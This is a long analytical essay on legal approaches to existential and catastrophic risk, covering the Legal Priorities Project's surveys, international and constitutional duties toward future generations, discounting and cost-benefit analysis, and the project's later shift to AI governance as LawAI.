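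Martínez and Winter took up this problem in *The Ordinary Meaning of Existential Risk*, which the Legal Priorities Project's report for 2022 lists as under review. According to the Project, the paper examines how people ordinarily understand and use the term, and how that might inform lawmakers. This is ex ante ordinary meaning analysis, in which researchers study how people understand a term before a legislature relies on it. For example, they might show people short descriptions of disasters, varying the number of deaths or the chance of recovery, to see when people start to call the risk existential. If the answers differ from what the drafters intend, the drafters can still choose another word or add a definition, which would be too late once a dispute had reached court.

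Congress has since chosen to define the term in one statute. Specialists use more than one definition, so a drafter who wanted to copy theirs would have to choose. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, writes that it is not completely clear what the notion amounts to. One open question is whether an event counts because of how badly history turns out afterwards, which a court could wait a very long time to see evidence of, or because of how much it damages humanity's prospects when it happens.

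### Who answered, and who was asking?

Neither Harris nor the Environmental Law Institute's post gives a response rate for the survey of academics, which matters because people often answer surveys on subjects they already care about. If law professors were evenly split on whether future people have a reasonable case for standing, but supporters were twice as likely as opponents to respond, two-thirds of the answers would be favourable. That is almost exactly what Martínez and Winter found for people living within the next century. There is no evidence that the sample was this skewed, but the difference in response rates needed to produce that result is fairly modest.

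Both authors also wanted a particular answer, since they had co-founded LPP and advocated the view they were testing. This doesn't make the data wrong. The main questions are neutrally worded and don't mention longtermism, and the authors published results that were inconvenient for them, such as the low score for AI. Their interest shows more in how they interpreted the results. Another researcher with the same data might have emphasized that most Americans would not let future people sue.

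Martínez and Tobia's survey is a useful comparison because it covered dozens of debates in legal theory and wasn't designed around protecting the future. They recruited more than six hundred American law professors through a public link and emails to staff at fifty highly ranked law schools. Respondents could also select themselves through the public link, but supporters of any one theory had less reason to respond in large numbers. The article discusses at length how representative the sample was and whether professors' answers reflect their actual beliefs.

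Some of the results depend heavily on the question asked. Just over 6% of these professors thought that any artificially intelligent beings count as persons under the law. In the global survey, just over a third saw a reasonable legal basis for giving sentient AI standing. The samples differed, but so did the questions, since respondents to the global survey had to assume that the AI could feel and judge only whether a reasonable basis existed. Questions about future people probably leave similar room for interpretation.

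A majority of the American professors also endorsed each of three approaches to reading statutes: textualism, which gives priority to the words; purposivism, which looks to what the law was meant to achieve; and pragmatism, which gives weight to practical consequences. These approaches can lead to different results in the same case. So it is normal for legal academics to endorse several principles and leave open which should prevail when they conflict. "The law should protect future people" may be another such principle.

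### Would they pay for it?

The survey of academics touched on costs only indirectly. Respondents thought the two most promising constitutional mechanisms were explicit standing for future generations and a guarantee that 1% of GDP would go towards protecting humanity from existential risks, though the differences between the options were small. In the United States, 1% of GDP is about $300 billion a year. Someone could easily believe that spending this much would reduce the risks and still vote against the taxes needed to raise the money.

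Protecting future people through law also requires rules specific enough to be broken. A respondent who gave far-future people 80 out of 100 didn't have to define a violation or say who would hold which rights. One reader who commented on the Verfassungsblog post argued that without solid criteria for a violation, legislators can do little more than write mission statements. In *Resisting the Allure of Future Generations' "Rights"*, Pinto e Netto (2026) similarly argues against treating future generations as present holders of rights, because the category is so vague that a court couldn't identify who holds the rights or how far they extend.

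Judges have to solve these problems, but none of these studies put a case before a judge. Researchers can run such experiments. The cross-cultural chapter cites *Judges in the Lab*, a 2021 study by Holger Spamann and colleagues. According to its subtitle, the study found that precedent had no effect and that common-law and civil-law judges did not differ. Few law professors would have predicted that, which is a good reason not to treat their opinions as a guide to how judges behave. A similar experiment could give judges a claim on behalf of people in the year 2200 that would place a real burden on a living defendant, and measure how many judges allowed it. LPP later dropped this line of research.

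Court decisions are a less controlled test than the surveys, and for a long time they were less encouraging. According to *Future generations litigation and transformative changes in environmental governance*, until recently judges did not widely and consistently endorse the growing legal recognition of future generations.

The surveys help explain why there was so little legal research on the long-term future, as the founders had asked. If most of the academics who answered are typical, the research wasn't scarce because their colleagues had considered the aim of protecting future people and rejected it. Martínez and Winter concluded that advocates might spend less effort persuading people of the principle and more turning it into policy. But people can accept a principle and still find something else more urgent. One advocate Bliss interviewed said that lawmakers often respond to talk of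 existential risk by pointing to all the "crocodiles closer to the boat".

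## What can existing law do about a catastrophe that has never happened?

Existing law may forbid lawmakers to ignore catastrophic risks, even when they have more urgent problems. International law and many constitutions contain duties that might cover these risks, and US agencies have to compare costs and benefits before they adopt a major rule. Hardly anyone who wrote this law was thinking about human extinction, so scholars have to argue that it applies.

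### International law

The claim by Villalobos, Maas and Winter that states already have a duty to mitigate existential risk is a bold one, because no treaty contains such a duty in general terms. A lawyer has to assemble it from narrower rules. These are some obvious candidates:

| Rule | What states must do | Where it falls short |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Never develop, make or stockpile biological weapons, and stop others from doing so on their territory | It has no inspectors, and it permits research for peaceful and protective purposes |
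| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament | It sets no deadline, and India, Israel and Pakistan never joined |
| International Health Regulations (2005) | Watch for outbreaks and report serious ones quickly to the World Health Organization | They deal mainly with outbreaks that have already begun |
| Right to life, in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) | Protect people's lives against foreseeable threats | States owe it to living people, mostly those within their own jurisdiction |
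| Duty to prevent significant harm across borders (customary law) | Use the means reasonably available to prevent it | It requires effort, not success, and the risk has to be foreseeable |

Customary law binds states even without a treaty, because states generally follow its rules and accept them as law. None of the treaties in the table mentions AI, so a duty to prevent an AI catastrophe would have to come mainly from the right to life or the customary duty.

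The customary duty has looked much stronger since July 2025, when the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, gave an advisory opinion on climate change. The court rejected several states' argument that the duty didn't extend to the climate because the harm is worldwide and comes from countless sources. According to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, the judges said that the duty arises when there is "a risk of significant harm to the environment". Foster (2025), in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, explains that under both treaties and custom, states must act with due diligence and do their utmost to mitigate climate change.

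A state complies with the rule if it does everything reasonably available to it, even if the harm still happens. It can also break the rule before any harm happens, by doing too little about the risk. This matters for existential risk, where a duty that could be broken only after the harm would be useless.

IGSD's *International Environmental Law and Policy 6th Ed Supplement Climate Change AOs* (2026) compares the ICJ's opinion with those of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights and the law of the sea tribunal. All three recognised climate change as an urgent existential threat and found that states must curb their emissions, including those of companies under their control. A request for a fourth opinion, from the Pan African Lawyers Union, was pending before the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights in August 2026.

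But the judges were probably not using "existential" in LPP's sense. Low-lying islands could disappear and millions of people could lose their homes without any danger of human extinction. The opinions are useful for what they require of states, but they don't show that any court has accepted existential risk as a legal category.

Getting from the ICJ's opinion to a duty to prevent an AI catastrophe takes several more steps. The opinion was about environmental harm. A virus that escapes from a badly run laboratory crosses borders much as smoke does, so a state that tolerated such laboratories might well breach the duty. The duty is harder to apply to an AI system that shuts down power grids abroad, although the underlying principle, that a state shouldn't let anyone use its territory to harm other states, is older than environmental law.

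It is also much harder to say what diligence would require for AI. On climate, the judges had decades of reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and an agreed temperature goal to measure states' actions against. Expert estimates of the risk from AI vary enormously, and there is no equivalent goal. A government could no longer claim that nobody had warned it, but it might argue that paying for a few safety tests was diligent enough.

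In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) reach a similar conclusion from a different starting point, the precautionary principle, which is roughly the idea that governments should act against serious threats without waiting for proof. They argue that this is a general principle of international law, and that states therefore have a positive obligation under the right to life to regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction. This directly addresses the lack of scientific certainty, but governments still disagree about whether precaution is a binding principle or only a sensible policy, so their premise may be as hard to establish as their conclusion.

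Even a clear duty is hard to enforce. Advisory opinions don't bind states the way judgments do, and the ICJ can decide a dispute only between states that have consented. The Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear weapons, tried in 2014 to enforce the duty to negotiate disarmament against all nine nuclear powers. Only India, Pakistan and the United Kingdom had accepted the court's jurisdiction in advance. In 2016 the court dismissed those three cases, finding that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed them.

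### Constitutions

Constitutional duties can have more practical effect, because many national courts can strike down a law that breaches them. In *The Rise of the Constitutional Protection of Future Generations*, Araújo and Koessler (2021) reviewed all written national constitutions, past and present. Of the 196 in force in 2021, 81 (41%) mentioned future generations.

Most constitutional clauses on future generations are recent. The shorter version of the paper, published on Verfassungsblog in 2022, traces the trend to the early 1990s, about two decades after constitutions began to protect the environment. Until 1989, future generations appeared mostly in preambles, next to words such as "liberty" and "posterity". Later drafters moved them into the main text and connected them with the environment, natural resources and public finance. Most of these clauses now impose a duty on the state,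 and only some refer to rights of future generations.

The clauses are especially common in Africa, Eastern Europe and Central Asia, where many countries wrote new constitutions after independence or the end of communism. Araújo and Koessler think universal language appealed to these countries partly because it signalled commitment to the international community. Donors encouraged it too, as when the International Monetary Fund urged Niger to create a constitutional fund for future generations. A government that adopts a clause to signal commitment or satisfy donors has little reason to welcome lawsuits based on it.

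In *Future Generations in Constitutional Law*, a 2020 thesis on the member states of the Council of Europe, Fuente Bravo found many constitutional references to future generations but almost no practice of applying them. He blames the "citizen-subject divide" and the "enforcer-beneficiary divide". Roughly, people who don't exist yet are not citizens who can make claims, and the people who could enforce a duty to future generations are not the ones it benefits.

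A German case shows how a court can get around both problems. Article 20a of Germany's constitution requires the state to protect the natural foundations of life, partly out of responsibility for future generations. In 2021, the Federal Constitutional Court held that parts of the national climate act were unconstitutional because they didn't say how Germany would cut its emissions after 2030. If Germany used up most of its remaining emissions budget before then, later cuts would have to be drastic enough to restrict almost everything people do. The court described this as an "advance interference-like effect" on freedom. It also held that courts can enforce Article 20a, even though the article gives nobody a right.

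The claimants were living people, many of them young, who relied on their own future freedom. The court said that people not yet born have no fundamental rights of their own, so the ruling protects future generations only because their interests overlap with those of today's young people. Pinto e Netto would welcome that, since she argues that constitutions already contain duties that can safeguard the future without giving rights to people who don't exist.

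The same reasoning would be hard to apply to an engineered virus or a dangerous AI system. Emissions use up a limited budget, and a court can identify who will have to live with what is left, but a laboratory accident has only a probability of happening and no budget to divide. The claimants also argued that the state had breached its duty to protect their lives and health. That argument would transfer most easily to other catastrophes, but the court rejected it because legislators have wide discretion in deciding how to protect people.

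The other countries that Araújo and Koessler studied closely offer less, and the examples from them are all environmental. Norway's Supreme Court treats the constitution's environmental clause as more than a declaration of principle but sets a very high threshold for enforcing it. Hungary has an ombudsman for future generations who can investigate, propose legislation and intervene in lawsuits, though the office is weaker than the one it replaced. In Brazil, a Supreme Court justice invoked the rights of future generations when she told the government to produce a plan against deforestation within 60 days, but a colleague then paused the case.

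The paper has at least reached people who advise on legislation. The Raad van State, the Dutch government's highest advisory body, cites it in a footnote to its annual report for 2025.

### Declarations and a planning law

The Legal Priorities Project also studied texts that were still in draft in 2022, including the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations and a UN declaration on future generations. It was particularly excited about the Maastricht Principles, which it expected to collect in one document existing obligations connected with existential risk, from early warning systems to reducing the risks of nuclear weapons, biological weapons, unaligned AI and totalitarianism.

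A group of experts adopted the Principles in February 2023. They aren't binding on states, so a lawyer who cites them still has to show that each obligation exists in another source of law. The UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on Future Generations in September 2024 as an annex to a broader agreement, the Pact for the Future. The Declaration has more political weight because governments negotiated it, but it isn't binding either.

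The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, quoted in Pielke's *Global Existential Risks*, defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". Specialists usually define it more broadly, to include a collapse or a tyranny from which humanity would never recover. The Act has a separate category, global catastrophic risk, for events that would seriously harm or set back civilisation worldwide, such as a virus that killed two billion people.

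The Act requires the Department of Homeland Security to coordinate an expert assessment of these risks, and to plan how the government would keep civilians alive and provide for their basic needs in a catastrophe. The research organisation RAND (2024) carried out the first assessment, with advice from officials at the department and the federal emergency agency. It covered AI, nuclear war, pandemics, severe climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes. But the Act is a planning law, and doesn't require the government to make any of these disasters less likely or place any duty on a company whose product might cause one.

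### Discounting the future

A general duty to reduce a risk gives little guidance on how much to spend on it. US regulators usually decide this using cost-benefit analysis, which compares a rule's expected gains and costs in money. The White House's Office of Management and Budget provides instructions for this analysis in Circular A-4, and its Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews the most significant rules.

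To include deaths, agencies use the "value of a statistical life". Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so a statistical life is worth $10 million. This figure measures what people will pay for slightly more safety and isn't a price for killing a particular person.

Agencies then mark down benefits that arrive later, using this formula:

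PV = B / (1 + r)^t

PV is the present value, B is the benefit when it arrives, r is the yearly discount rate and t is the number of years until then. At 7%, saving a million lives in 200 years counts the same as saving about 1.3 lives today. At 3%, it counts as about 2,700 lives, and at 2% as about 19,000. Lowering the rate from 3% to 2% therefore makes the same lives count about seven times as much.

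There are decent reasons to discount money. A dollar invested today will usually be worth more later, and future people will probably be richer than we are. Most people also prefer to have good things sooner. It's much less clear that any of this makes a death in 2226 less bad than one in 2026. The 2003 version of Circular A-4 recognised the problem, noting that future citizens can't take part in choices that affect them. It suggested, among other options, discounting in the normal way and adding an explicit discussion of the effects on later generations.

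The economics has changed since then. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, reports a consensus in favour of discount rates that decline over time, as a hedge against the possibility that future people will be poorer than expected. Declining rates also follow from uncertainty about the right rate. Suppose it is equally likely to be 1% or 7%. A million lives in 200 years have a present value of about 137,000 lives at 1% and almost none at 7%, so the average present value is about 68,000. Discounting at the average rate of 4% would instead give about 390. The longer the period, the more the average present value depends on the lower rate, so the effective discount rate falls.

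The US rule has changed twice recently. In 2023, the Biden administration replaced the 2003 circular with one that set a discount rate of 2%, with lower rates for effects in the distant future. LawAI supported many of the reforms in the draft but asked the government to go further by explicitly including catastrophic and existential risks, even distant ones, counting future generations when analysing who gains and loses, and using a rate of zero for irreversible effects. In January 2025, President Trump ordered the budget office to revoke the new circular and reinstate the 2003 one, under which agencies calculate results at both 3% and 7%. They may add a calculation at a lower rate, though not zero, if a regulation has important effects across generations.

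### Risks in the near future

Discounting makes much less difference to a catastrophe that could happen soon. Suppose a policy cuts the near-term risk of extinction by 1 in 10,000. In a country of 330 million people, that saves an expected 33,000 lives, worth $330 billion at $10 million each. If the benefit arrived after ten years, it would still be worth about $168 billion at a 7% discount rate and $246 billion at 3%.

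In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley base their case for prevention on calculations like these. They count only catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people. Combining Toby Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they get a 17% risk over the next century, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

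In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley propose a package of measures that includes prototype vaccines, better detection of new viruses, steps to reduce the risk of nuclear war, and research on AI safety. They estimate that it would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and assume that it would cut the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. They value each life at $7 million, the lowest figure in the US Department of Transportation's range, and discount the total at 7% a year for ten years. This gives a benefit of $646 billion, well above the cost. About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans who are already alive.

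So the argument doesn't depend on longtermism, and Shulman and Thornley think even longtermists should prefer ordinary cost-benefit analysis in politics. A government that treated the loss of all future generations as overwhelmingly bad would have to impose huge costs on its citizens for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would remove it. They think cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much. Longtermists could still persuade people to pay for extras such as refuges to help civilisation recover.

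The obvious weakness is the figure of 0.1 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley acknowledge they don't have space to defend fully. They ask readers to imagine a vast number of worlds like ours, and suggest that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That may be right, but on their cautious assumptions the package costs more than it's worth if the true figure is below about 0.06, and nobody can measure the difference between 0.06 and 0.1.

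One of their calculations doesn't require estimating the risk of something that has never happened. By one estimate, Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, so it would be worth spending up to $32 billion a year to cut the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points. Pandemics that bad have come about once a century, so this would reduce a 1% annual risk by a fifth. The pandemic measures in the package would cost less than $32 billion a year, and they would also help against an engineered virus.

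The argument also has a legal limit, because Circular A-4 covers regulations, while most of this package is spending that Congress would have to approve. No law requires Congress to fund everything that would pass a cost-benefit test.

### Can an agency use a probability that it has to guess?

In 2022, LPP held a writing competition on how cost-benefit analysis could better account for existential and catastrophic risks. The judges included Benjamin Eidelson of Harvard Law School, Arden Rowell of the University of Illinois and Rich Theroux, a retired OIRA economist. They awarded six papers prizes of between $2,500 and $30,000, and LPP published the top three. Alasdair Phillips-Robins won first prize with a paper inspired by his summer fellowship at LPP. LPP had anonymised the entries, and its own staff didn't judge them. Daniel Farber and Michael Livermore, both established law professors,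 won second prizes.

In *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, Phillips-Robins (2022) observed that no public regulatory assessment had yet tried to calculate the value of mitigating pandemics, preventing bioterrorism or regulating misaligned AI. He proposed amending Circular A-4 to explain how agencies should analyse catastrophic risks, using numbers as far as possible. He also proposed non-binding principles to encourage agencies to keep a register of the risks in their field and not to ignore one merely because its probability fell below an arbitrary threshold. Finally, he proposed an executive order requiring relevant agencies to send OIRA a yearly plan with expert estimates of the risks and proposals for reducing them.

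Agencies can sometimes legally ignore such risks. In 1983, the Supreme Court let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission license reactors on the assumption that permanently stored nuclear waste would release nothing harmful into the environment. An amended circular wouldn't overturn that decision, but it could make agencies explain why they treat a risk as zero.

Phillips-Robins and Farber disagree about what to do when nobody knows the probability of a harm. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024) distinguishes several situations. An agency may know that an activity has a 1-in-100,000 chance of killing someone, or only that the chance is between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 40,000. If it has a range, it can still do the calculation for both ends. Sometimes it can't give even a range, which is what decision theorists usually mean by "deep uncertainty".

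Phillips-Robins thinks deep uncertainty is an incoherent idea in practical policymaking. Someone at a crossing has to cross or wait, and either choice implies a view of the danger. A regulator who does nothing about AI is likewise judging that the costs of acting would outweigh the benefits. Since every choice implies some estimate of probability, it's better to state the estimate and improve it.

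This proves less than he needs. Crossing the road shows that someone thinks the chance of being hit is low enough, but not whether they think it is 1 in a million or 1 in 100 million. That difference hardly matters in an ordinary case, but it can decide the result of a calculation with billions of deaths on one side.

His criticism of the precautionary principle is stronger. One version of the principle, maximin, requires choosing the option with the least bad worst case. A regulator who followed it would reject a heart drug likely to save thousands of lives if there were a 0.001% chance that the trials had missed a serious long-term danger. Often both options risk catastrophe. Research on new viruses might prevent the next pandemic or cause it, so a regulator can't decide whether to allow or ban the research just by trying to avoid the worst case.

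Farber accepts that maximin is a blunt tool, but thinks deep uncertainty is real and that decision science offers better ways to handle it. One gives weight to both the best and the worst plausible outcome:

Value = α × worst case + (1 − α) × best case

The number α, between 0 and 1, measures pessimism. Suppose one model predicts that an unregulated technology will do $1 billion of harm, another predicts $10 billion, and nobody knows which is right. A pessimist who sets α at 0.8 treats the harm as $8.2 billion and would support a rule that prevented it at a cost of $5 billion. An optimist who sets α at 0.3 treats it as $3.7 billion and would oppose the same rule. Farber likes this method because the choice of α is a value judgement that politicians should make where journalists and legislators can see it. In other analyses, experts may hide that judgement in technical assumptions.

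But an agency also has to decide which best and worst cases are plausible enough to include. If the worst case were human extinction, it would dominate almost any sum, so someone would have to judge whether extinction was likely enough to count. Farber's method was supposed to avoid such judgements about probability.

RAND's Robust Decision Making, another method that Farber discusses, keeps more of the uncertainty in the analysis. Analysts run a computer model under hundreds or thousands of different assumptions and look for policies that do reasonably well in most of them. They then work out where those policies fail, redesign them and try again. This works better for problems such as rising sea levels, which scientists can model reasonably well, than for those such as runaway AI, because nobody has a good enough model of them.

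Farber based his draft guidance on the rules for handling missing information in environmental impact statements, because agencies and courts already knew them. On Legal Planet (2022), a blog on environmental law, he wrote that the exact wording mattered less than treating deep uncertainty as a central issue. That point still applies even though in 2025 the White House withdrew the regulations he had used as his model.

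### Tiny chances of enormous harm

Even a well-founded probability can cause trouble when the harm is large enough. Many disasters follow a fat-tailed distribution, in which extreme events are much more common than in a bell curve. Between 1871 and 2021, for example, the largest monthly rise in US share prices was 50.3%. If monthly changes had followed a bell curve with the same average and spread, the largest rise would have been about 16%.

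The chance of extreme outcomes can matter more than the best estimate. According to the figures Phillips-Robins uses, there is about a 5% chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the planet by more than five degrees. If the probabilities follow a bell curve, there is little chance of more than six degrees, but if they fall off more slowly (a "fat tail"), the chance of more than ten is above 1%. The economist Martin Weitzman showed that, under certain assumptions about uncertainty and people's aversion to risk, the expected loss becomes infinite, which implies that society should pay almost everything it has to avoid the danger.

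No real loss is infinite, so analysts can impose a limit, but the result then depends heavily on the limit they choose. Phillips-Robins concludes that agencies should treat the numbers as an indication of which way to go, not as the answer.

A related problem is that a tiny chance of a vast benefit can outweigh a near-certain smaller one. A programme against air pollution might be almost certain to save several thousand lives, but research with a minute chance of preventing extinction could still be the better choice if extinction is bad enough. On this reasoning, the mere suggestion that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth could justify banning it. Philosophers call this kind of conclusion "fanaticism". In one well-known version, "Pascal's mugging", someone extracts money by promising an astronomical reward that the victim can't quite rule out.

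Phillips-Robins argues that a claim that a policy will save billions of lives deserves more scepticism than a claim that it will save ten. The probability assigned to the claim should therefore fall as the promised benefit grows, perhaps fast enough to cancel the gain. Phillips-Robins also proposes that if a calculation depends on a tiny chance of an enormous benefit, the agency should have to make a plausible case in words as well. That requirement would probably stop the ban on accelerators. It would do less to separate good proposals on AI or engineered viruses from bad ones, because a plausible case is easy to make for both.

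Counting only living citizens also gives some protection. At $10 million each, the lives of all 330 million Americans are worth $3,300 trillion, so a policy that cut the risk of extinction by one in a billion would be worth at most $3.3 million. That might justify a small study but not a ban on anything important. If every future person counted equally, without discounting, the value would have no obvious upper limit. LawAI's proposed zero discount rate for irreversible effects would therefore bring the problem back, because extinction is irreversible.

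### Nobody's job

Livermore (2022) argues in *Catastrophic Risk Review* that cost-benefit analysis has played little part in managing catastrophic risk mainly for procedural reasons, though its methods could also be improved. OIRA mostly reacts to what agencies send it. If no agency proposes a rule on engineered viruses, nobody compares the cost of such a rule with the cost of doing nothing.

He therefore wants OIRA to take the initiative. His draft executive order would have it convene a working group to review catastrophic risks across the government and weigh the costs and benefits of possible responses. OIRA has taken the initiative before. Under George W. Bush, it sent agencies "prompt letters" suggesting subjects for regulation, and under Barack Obama it oversaw a review of old rules and helped coordinate a common estimate of the damage done by carbon emissions.

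Phillips-Robins found no public attempts by agencies to analyse these risks, which fits Livermore's diagnosis better than the idea that agencies tried and found the mathematics too hard. But his remedy depends on the president, and a White House that wants fewer regulations can decline to use it, as the quick reversal of the 2023 circular suggests. A review can also only produce recommendations. If it found a cheap way to make an AI disaster less likely, an agency could impose it on companies only if Congress had already given that agency the power.

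## Why did the project turn to AI?

The competition on cost-benefit analysis was one of the last large projects in which the Legal Priorities Project (LPP) treated catastrophic risks together. In its 2022 annual report, published on 2 May 2023, LPP announced that AI would become "more central" to its research, and it planned no major new projects on general legal protection for future generations. Within about a year it had a new name and was working only on AI, which went further than it had announced.

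### The reasons LPP gave

LPP's staff pointed to five developments:

- Forecasts of when transformative AI would arrive had become much shorter. (Transformative AI usually means AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did.)
- ChatGPT, Microsoft's Bing chatbot and GPT-4 had made policymakers and legal academics take AI more seriously.
- Researchers increasingly agreed on what would help, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and regulating the computing power that goes into them.
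- Policymakers and academics had grown warier of longtermism since the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was one of effective altruism's biggest donors.
- LPP thought it had already done much to show that protecting future generations was common sense, so more research on this would add less.

The staff admitted that they had not anticipated the shorter forecasts two and a half years earlier, around the time of LPP's launch.

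The reaction to FTX and the diminishing returns were reasons to stop working on future generations in general, but they didn't favour AI over other risks. A lawyer can argue for safer virus laboratories without mentioning longtermism, just as Shulman and Thornley argued for preventing catastrophes on ordinary cost-benefit grounds. The case for choosing AI over biological risk therefore depended on the shorter forecasts, the new attention and the agreement about what to do.

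The claim of success was also somewhat overstated. LPP had published surveys, organised a symposium and contributed to the Maastricht Principles, but it didn't name a statute or judgment that its work had changed. The better argument for stopping was that most people in its surveys already agreed with the principle, so another survey with the same result would not have achieved much.

### Did the ranking method lead to AI?

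Shorter forecast timelines matter a lot by LPP's own criteria. Lawyers can spend ten years building an academic field if a dangerous technology is fifty years away, but if it's only ten years away, most of the benefit has to come from work that decision-makers can use soon. Agreement on useful measures also made the problem look more tractable.

But the attention AI received after ChatGPT made it less neglected, which counts against prioritising it under the same criteria. LPP answered that some newly interested policymakers would recognise AI's power without worrying about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They might then pass bad rules that would be hard to reverse, so good legal advice would be more valuable than before. That's plausible, but it's a prediction about policymakers, and others in a crowded field can give good advice without LPP.

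In its later account of its origins, LawAI says it turned to AI because AI was the most important legal challenge and there was a clear gap in rigorous legal research on it. The account mentions neither longtermism nor FTX. The gap was real, but other people were starting to fill it. *Open Questions in Law and AI Safety* (Arbel, Copus and colleagues, March 2024) argued for AI safety law as a field of scholarship. At least three of its eight authors had links to the organisation, then or later. Noam Kolt had joined LPP as a research affiliate in 2022, and Alan Rozenshtein and Chinmayi Sharma were affiliated with LawAI by 2025. So the paper reflected both outside interest and the growth of LPP's own network.

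LPP's staff and board probably also influenced the turn to AI, though its own explanation doesn't mention this. In early 2022 it advertised three permanent posts and one visiting post for senior researchers, received 79 applications and hired one person, Matthijs Maas, who specialised in AI governance. Much of the planned work for 2023 was his. Three of the five board members also worked for organisations concerned with AI: O'Keefe and Jade Leung at OpenAI, and Schuett at GovAI. People in those jobs may have seen the technology coming sooner than most lawyers, but they may also have overrated the subject they knew best.

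The 2022 report also extended ranking from choosing problems to choosing laws. Under LPP's "Most Important Case Hypothesis", a law's overall effect may depend mainly on how it works in a few extreme cases. Suppose a law requiring AI developers to report dangerous test results costs companies $50 million and does nothing useful in most years. If there is a 5% chance that some model will threaten a disaster costing $1 trillion, and the law makes officials one percentage point more likely to prevent it, the expected benefit is $500 million, ten times the law's cost.

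LPP wanted to work with forecasters on estimates like these, though it warned that the hypothesis might fail entirely. Researchers have to guess the extreme case in advance. If they guess wrong, they may recommend a law for a disaster that never comes, and people will still bear the law's ordinary burdens.

### The professors' doubts

Legal academics had rated AI the least promising of seven problems for legal action, with 56% believing that feasible, predictable legal mechanisms existed to address it, compared with 84% for climate change. At first sight, these experts' doubts suggest that LPP's lawyers might have achieved more by working on another problem.

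Even with considerable doubt about tractability, however, the method can still rank AI first. If we treat these percentages as a rough measure of tractability, AI scores two-thirds as high as climate change. But Ord thought AI a hundred times as likely to cause an existential catastrophe, so its overall score is still about 67 times as high. AI's overall score is only about 2.6 times that of biological risks, which scored 65% for tractability, because Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics was a third of his estimate for AI. Neither ratio should be taken literally, because the share of professors who think a mechanism exists doesn't measure how much progress another lawyer would make, and estimates like Ord's could be wrong by far more than a factor of 2.6. AI clearly ranks above climate change on these numbers, but they aren't reason enough to drop biological risk altogether.

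Low confidence can also be a sign of neglect. If most law professors have never thought about AI risk, they won't know of any legal tools for it, and the first few people to look may find the easy ones.

The professors' doubts may have been reasonable when they answered in 2021 and out of date two years later. It was hard at the time to say what a law on AI safety should require, and a court can't enforce an order to give an AI system good values. By 2023, researchers were proposing measures that a court could enforce, such as requiring certain tests on every model trained with more than a stated amount of computing power.

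### What LPP changed

| Decision in 2023 | LPP's reasoning | The institute in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More work on AI, less on other risks | Shorter forecasts made AI more urgent | AI is its only subject |
| US law first | If transformative AI came soon, a US company would probably build it | It has a US team and an EU team |
| Reports for decision-makers before journal articles | Reports are quicker to publish and easier to tailor | It publishes reports, law review articles and books |
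| Fewer studies meant mainly to win over academics | These had assumed that there was more time | No team has a workstream on them |
| No major new projects on general protection for future generations | Diminishing returns | Its mission statement no longer mentions them |

The studies in the fourth row included the surveys of law professors and a planned encyclopedia entry on legal longtermism. LPP did not intend to cut its fellowships and other training.

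LawAI lists reports from September to November 2023 on international AI institutions, open-source models and the basic concepts of AI governance. In *Advanced AI governance*, Maas (2023) reviewed the literature in more than a hundred pages and estimated that he had covered at most about 70% of the relevant work. He included far more than legal scholarship, so the review shows that the wider field had a large literature, but not that AI law was crowded. The review and two companion reports came to 283 pages, a lot for a busy official to read, and LPP suggested that readers short of time stick to the summaries.

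### The new name

LawAI's account of its origins doesn't date the change of name, but forum posts place it within a period of about ten weeks. *Three new reports reviewing research and concepts in advanced AI governance*, posted on the EA Forum on 28 November 2023, still called the organisation LPP. On 8 February 2024, *LawAI's Summer Research Fellowship* described it as "formerly the Legal Priorities Project" (LawAI, 2024).

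Maas's literature review seems to contradict this, since it has LawAI's name on the cover and the date November 2023. But one of its footnotes links to a companion report on LPP's old website, so the institute probably put the new name on a later copy.

LPP had begun to change its vocabulary before it changed its name. In early 2023, it held a "Law & Longtermism" dinner for people attending an effective altruism conference in the San Francisco Bay Area. Later that year, according to LPP's forum posts, it held a "Law & AI" dinner at the Boston conference.

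### What happened to the other subjects?

LPP had put the most work into biological risk. Laurens Prins, its head of legal strategies, interviewed specialists and identified ten intermediate goals that might reduce the danger. He then surveyed people in fields such as public health, pharmaceuticals, law and grantmaking about which risk factors, goals and actors should come first. In its annual report, LPP wrote that it planned to publish its biosecurity work by mid-2023, but elsewhere in the same document it called Prins's report internal.

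The other programmes were much smaller. In 2022 Daniel Bertram wrote a chapter on extreme climate change for the research agenda, and Andrew Stawasz and Jeff Sebo wrote a blog article connecting animal law with legal longtermism. LPP reported no work on space that year.

The project still planned an experiment with real judges. Martínez, Winter and Piotr Bystranowski wanted to give groups of judges the same cases about catastrophic risk but different laws, to see which laws reduced the risk most and how willing judges were to intervene against a government. The cases would have covered pandemics and climate change as well as AI. Unfortunately, none of the institute's current workstreams includes the experiment.

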